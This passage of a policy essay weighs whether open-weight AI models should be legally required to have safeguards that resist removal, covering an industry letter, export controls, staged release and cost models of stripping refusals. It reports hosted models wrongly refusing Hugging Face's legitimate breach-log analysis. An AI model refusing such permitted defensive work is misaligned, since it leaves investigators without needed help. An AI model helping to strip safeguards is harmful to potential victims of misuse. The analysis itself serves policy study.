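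On July 24, technology companies answered with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that it had 25 signatories when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it that day. CBS News later counted more than 70, and by August 3 more than 270 had signed, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. Venice, which sells access to a model with its safeguards removed, also signed.

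The letter's signatories concede that developers can't control weights after releasing them and that altered versions are hard to trace, but they argue that prohibition is the wrong response. In their view, defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and outsiders can find and fix flaws in a model they can inspect. They also warn that relying on a few closed models would create "single points of failure". They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Özcan and colleagues take nearly the opposite position on waiting for proof.

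The letter doesn't discuss requiring resistance to removal. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, interprets it as an attempt to prevent a ban or limits on open weights. A signatory could consistently oppose such restrictions and accept a modest standard for resistance to removal.

Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on the company's website that it had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good. He agreed with the letter about competition and customers' control, but not about safety. He thinks it at least as likely that openness makes safeguards harder to develop and helps attackers more than defenders. For example, he fears that a capable model could help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

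Amodei wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He would use the test results to determine whether open models are riskier. He also mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separate modules as a possible way to make them safer.

Both sides have money at stake. *Cui Bono*, a newsletter article, points out that Amodei's proposals suit a company that sells access to closed models, and that many signatories of the industry letter profit when customers run models independently. Two days before that letter, the Little Tech Association told the White House that 179 startups depended on cheap foreign models to survive. These interests are a good reason to have someone independent run the tests, but they don't show that either side is wrong.

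### Whether an unattainable standard amounts to a ban

An absolute standard would in effect ban open weights, because no known defense meets it. Neither Amodei nor MacCarthy wants that outcome. MacCarthy calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea".

Supporters of a requirement can reply that the law could set a lower standard, as American engine rules do for adjustable settings, and apply it only to dangerous models. Amodei notes that recent industry proposals for testing would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

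The reply is sound in principle, but today's resistance training adds only a few dollars to an attacker's computing costs. Requiring that removal cost at least $20 would stop nobody, and no developer has shown that it could raise the cost of removing refusals to $20,000. Until the technology improves, a standard high enough to deter attackers would amount to a ban on the models it covers.

A supporter could accept this and defend the ban as much narrower than a ban on open weights, since it would cover only models that would be dangerous without their safeguards. MacCarthy takes roughly this view, since he thinks the government should ban models that fail its safety reviews. But the decision would then depend on how dangerous the model is without its safeguards, and their resistance to removal would matter only as a possible way for a developer to get permission to publish.

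### Foreign models

A requirement in one country doesn't bind developers elsewhere. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that policymakers should ask whether restricting a provider controls a capability or only determines who gets it easily. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, because bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway.

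Chinese models are already close substitutes for American ones for many purposes. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that they account for about 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter, and that US government evaluators put two leading Chinese models six to eight months behind the American frontier. If only the United States required models to resist safeguard removal, someone intent on misuse could wait less than a year for a comparable foreign model without that resistance.

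MacCarthy answers that governments outlaw many things that determined criminals can still get, and that bans on guns have improved public safety. Most people would have to get a forbidden model from a site such as Hugging Face or run it on a large company's servers, and both are subject to American law. He would also make compliance a condition of selling any model in the United States, which would give the US government something to bargain with in talks with China.

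The comparison with guns is weaker than it looks, because deleting a model file, unlike seizing a gun, may leave many other copies in circulation. A ban would still keep forbidden models out of ordinary products and away from casual users, but it would do little to stop the misuse Amodei worries about. He points out that bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, and he thinks testing would have to be global to work. He considers limited cooperation possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

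The foreign supply of open-weight models may also be less reliable than the objection assumes. In July 2026, Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discussed reports that China's commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting the transfer of weights abroad. By October, new export controls on AI had been proposed. Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply now but is making clear that it can. Such controls could reduce the supply of future models, though people would keep the ones they had already downloaded.

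### Research, defense and legitimate adaptation

Safeguards that resist removal can also hinder people with good reasons to change a model. The industry letter lists adaptation among the main benefits of open weights, and Özcan and colleagues value independent researchers' ability to stress-test a model directly. A researcher who wants to measure a model's worst behavior has to remove its refusals first.

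Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 break-in supports the letter's claim about defenders. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), hosted models refused to analyze the log of more than 17,000 events because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. CBS News named Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused.

The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers. The AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack.

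This is good evidence that defenders benefit from open weights, but weaker evidence against resistance to removal, because Hugging Face doesn't report altering GLM-5.2's safeguards. How much a model refuses is separate from how hard its refusals are to remove, so a model that allowed the analysis would have worked just as well if its other refusals had been permanent. If GLM-5.2 had wrongly refused, however, the staff would have wanted to change it quickly, and a resistant safeguard would have prevented them from doing so.

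Hugging Face says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it shared its feedback with the providers. The providers could give verified defenders a version with fewer refusals. That would have solved the problem of refusals, but the credentials would still have left Hugging Face's systems. A company attacked outside working hours may also not have time to apply for access.

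For adaptation in general, the objection is stronger against resistance training than against data filtering, because resistance training has damaged ordinary use much more. A law that required resistance without limiting that damage would give developers no reason to choose data filtering. An exemption for researchers would help only if the developer also gave them an unprotected version, which any of them could leak.

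### Who decides what people may ask

The developer of a removal program, the clearest example of someone who removes models' safeguards on principle, told NPR that a few companies shouldn't decide what is acceptable. A related worry in the industry letter is that a few closed providers would control a critical technology.

One argument against requiring resistance to removal is that it would bind users to refusals that developers choose without any legislature's approval. For now, a user who thinks a refusal is foolish or political can download a version of the model without it. A requirement would take away that option, so the objection gets stronger as methods for resisting removal improve.

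The best reply is to limit which safeguards must resist removal. A law could list a few subjects, such as weapons capable of mass casualties and the sexual abuse of children, and leave people free to remove all other refusals. Few people would consider access to nerve agent instructions an important freedom. Elected lawmakers would write the list. Data filtering is also well suited to a narrow list of specialized subjects.

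But a short list can grow, and governments differ on what belongs on it. A state that wanted models to refuse questions about a massacre could use the same technology and kind of law. American courts might limit the list. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include free-speech protections either way.

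### Whether the remover is responsible

If someone deliberately removes a model's safeguards and uses it to hurt people, it seems natural to blame that person. New York's highest court took a similar view in the case of the altered molding machine.

But blaming the remover works poorly when someone else carries out the attack. Suppose a hobbyist in one country removes a model's safeguards and posts the result, and two years later a stranger in another country uses it in an attack. The stranger is guilty of the attack but may be dead, unidentified or unable to compensate the victims. The hobbyist didn't intend an attack. The developer is often the only one of the three whom a court can easily find, although that alone doesn't put the developer at fault.

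Contracts don't fully prevent misuse. Meta's license forbade military use of its open-weight models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes, according to Özcan and colleagues.

An attacker and a developer can both be responsible. A court can punish the attacker while a regulator requires the developer to take precautions, just as a bank is expected to have a vault even though burglary is a crime. The attacker's responsibility still limits what the law should demand of the developer. Requiring a developer to test for a foreseeable danger is reasonable, but holding it liable for everything strangers do would punish it for things it can't control.

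### Four possible rules

These arguments bear differently on different rules. The table compares what an inspector would check under four of them.

| Rule | What an inspector would check | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute non-removability | Whether anyone has removed the safeguard and kept the model useful | Leave out safeguards that might fail, or claim that each successful attack ruined the model |
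| Minimum cost of removal | How much money and time independent testers needed | Train the model to withstand the testers' usual methods, or hire slow, expensive testers |
| Mandatory removal test with a release threshold | How dangerous the model is after testers strip it and train it further | Make a weak attempt, or publish a tool that raises the model's ability after it passes |
| Duties on hosts, deployers and modifiers | Whether hosts act on reports, what a sample of uploads will answer, and what records deployers keep | Rename files, open new accounts, move abroad, or avoid testing uploads so as not to know |

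If a rule required safeguards to be impossible to remove, an inspector could prove that a model violated it but could never prove that a model complied. A developer might pass every check before release and be in breach a week later, when it could no longer fix the model. The rule would also give developers a reason to include fewer safeguards, since each one they include is one that someone might remove. It would therefore need a second rule specifying which safeguards a model must have.

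A minimum cost of removal can at least be measured, but the measurement goes out of date. If removal costs $10,000 in January and somebody automates the method in June, the price may drop to $10 when the weights are already public. An inspector could demand a margin for this, but nobody knows how large it should be. The rule would also need to define cost, because finding a method may take a specialist months while repeating it takes minutes, and a developer would prefer to include the time spent finding it.

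A developer can pass a removal test with a release threshold without making safeguards resist removal, by building a model that isn't dangerous when they are stripped. OpenAI argued that gpt-oss was such a model. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI compared it with the risk from existing models, a "moving target", and did so under its own framework and without outside oversight. They add that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. A fixed public threshold and an independent tester would address these objections.

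The test would still make errors. Because a model's danger score depends heavily on the removal method, the choice of method could decide whether the developer may publish. The inspector should therefore attack the model independently and not just read the developer's report. This rule would also forbid some releases outright, and its supporters still have to say who sets the threshold and on what evidence.

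Duties on hosts, deployers and modifiers don't require the developer to do anything impossible. They also reach the places where most people get models stripped of their safeguards. But they can't reach a private computer, and a duty to take down every stripped model would affect security testers and novelists as well as criminals. Limiting that duty to copies of models that failed a removal test, or would have failed one, would spare most lawful users. It would also give hosts a list to check, although they would still have to recognize renamed files.

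### Whom a minimum-cost rule stops

Suppose a law lets a developer publish a powerful model only if removing its safeguards costs at least $10,000, and a developer somehow meets this requirement. A thousand people want a copy without the safeguards. Of these, 900 would spend up to $100, 95 would spend up to $5,000, and five skilled people would spend up to $50,000.

If each person had to do the work alone, the rule would stop 995 of them. But any of the five can post the result, and then the other 995 pay nothing. If each of the five has a 20% chance of stripping the model and publishing it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is:

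1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

The rule therefore has only a 33% chance of keeping the model from the 995, and on average it stops about 326 people. To cut the chance of publication to 10%, the rule would have to reduce each skilled person's chance from 20% to about 2%. Added expense alone wouldn't do that, since all five can already afford the work.

Raising the minimum to $100,000 would make removal too expensive for any one person in the example, but a company could still pay. A company with 10,000 customers could recover the cost by charging each of them $10, and Venice has already paid for a model with its safeguards removed, whose weights became public. The thousand people could also pool their budgets, which total $815,000.

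A rule requiring safeguards to resist removal most reliably stops law-abiding people. A criminal would download a copy that someone else had already stripped of its safeguards, but a hospital that wanted to adapt the model wouldn't build on a stranger's copy. If the safeguards also got in the way of ordinary fine-tuning, the hospital would have to do all the work of overcoming that obstacle itself or give up.

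The rule could still have two benefits. If the safeguards also survived harmless fine-tuning, businesses would be less likely to lose them by accident. And if the five needed three months to find a removal method, defenders would gain three months. A rule meant to give defenders time should therefore set a minimum number of weeks that removal must take.

### Export controls

Governments could restrict who has access to models instead of how they are built. The United States tried this on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its closed models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lawfare reports that the order cited a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking, and that it was the first American export control on an AI model rather than on the chips used to train one.

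The order was an unpublished letter requiring a license for any foreign user. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time. According to National Law Review, a second letter on June 26 exempted some trusted partners, and Fable returned on July 1 with additional safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions. Harvard Law Review calls it an unsettled question whether a provider "exports" anything when a foreigner sends a prompt and gets an answer.

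The order took effect quickly because Anthropic could switch off access to its models, which a developer cannot do once weights are published. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download, and National Law Review describes Chinese models as appealing partly because they have no American off switch. Abruptly restricting hosted models may therefore push customers toward models whose safeguards they can remove.

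Export controls applied to open weights before release would work like a ban. An article in Just Security, an online journal, argues that developers would have to verify every user's identity, which would end open access and do little about domestic misuse. It recommends deciding model by model. The International Center for Law & Economics wants the government to abandon controls that fail and preserve a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely.

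Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risk, but only at the right chokepoints. Amodei favors controls on chips. He argues that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, and that a shortage would indirectly hamper the training of models that American law can't reach. According to another article in Just Security, such controls will buy time at best. They don't affect how easily someone can strip the safeguards from a model that already exists, so at most they would delay more dangerous foreign models.

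### Staged release

Under staged release, a developer gives access to a few people first and widens it as evidence comes in. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered version, in which more capable models must meet stricter conditions and developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks. In their later article, they suggest that developers might share some weights only with verified users for approved purposes, much as hospitals restrict access to medical databases.

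The hosted stages have a clear advantage over a single decision to publish because the developer can watch how people misuse the model, repeat the removal test with newer methods and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Z.AI staged the release of GLM-5.3 in roughly this way. If the model turns out to be harmless, the drawback is a delay.

Giving weights to verified users is riskier, because each of them could leak the file or have it stolen. If 500 organizations hold the weights and each has a 0.1% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. With 20 organizations, it is about 2%. Sharing weights with a small group of testers is therefore fairly safe, but a program large enough to satisfy most researchers may eventually make the weights public.

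Staged release also leaves the decision with the developer unless the law specifies what evidence must support each step. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for when to publish weights, so one company can publish the weights of a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A developer losing customers to a faster rival will be tempted to shorten the stages. An inspector could check the length of each stage and the results of each test, but would need a threshold like the one in a mandatory removal test to decide whether the model may move to the next stage.
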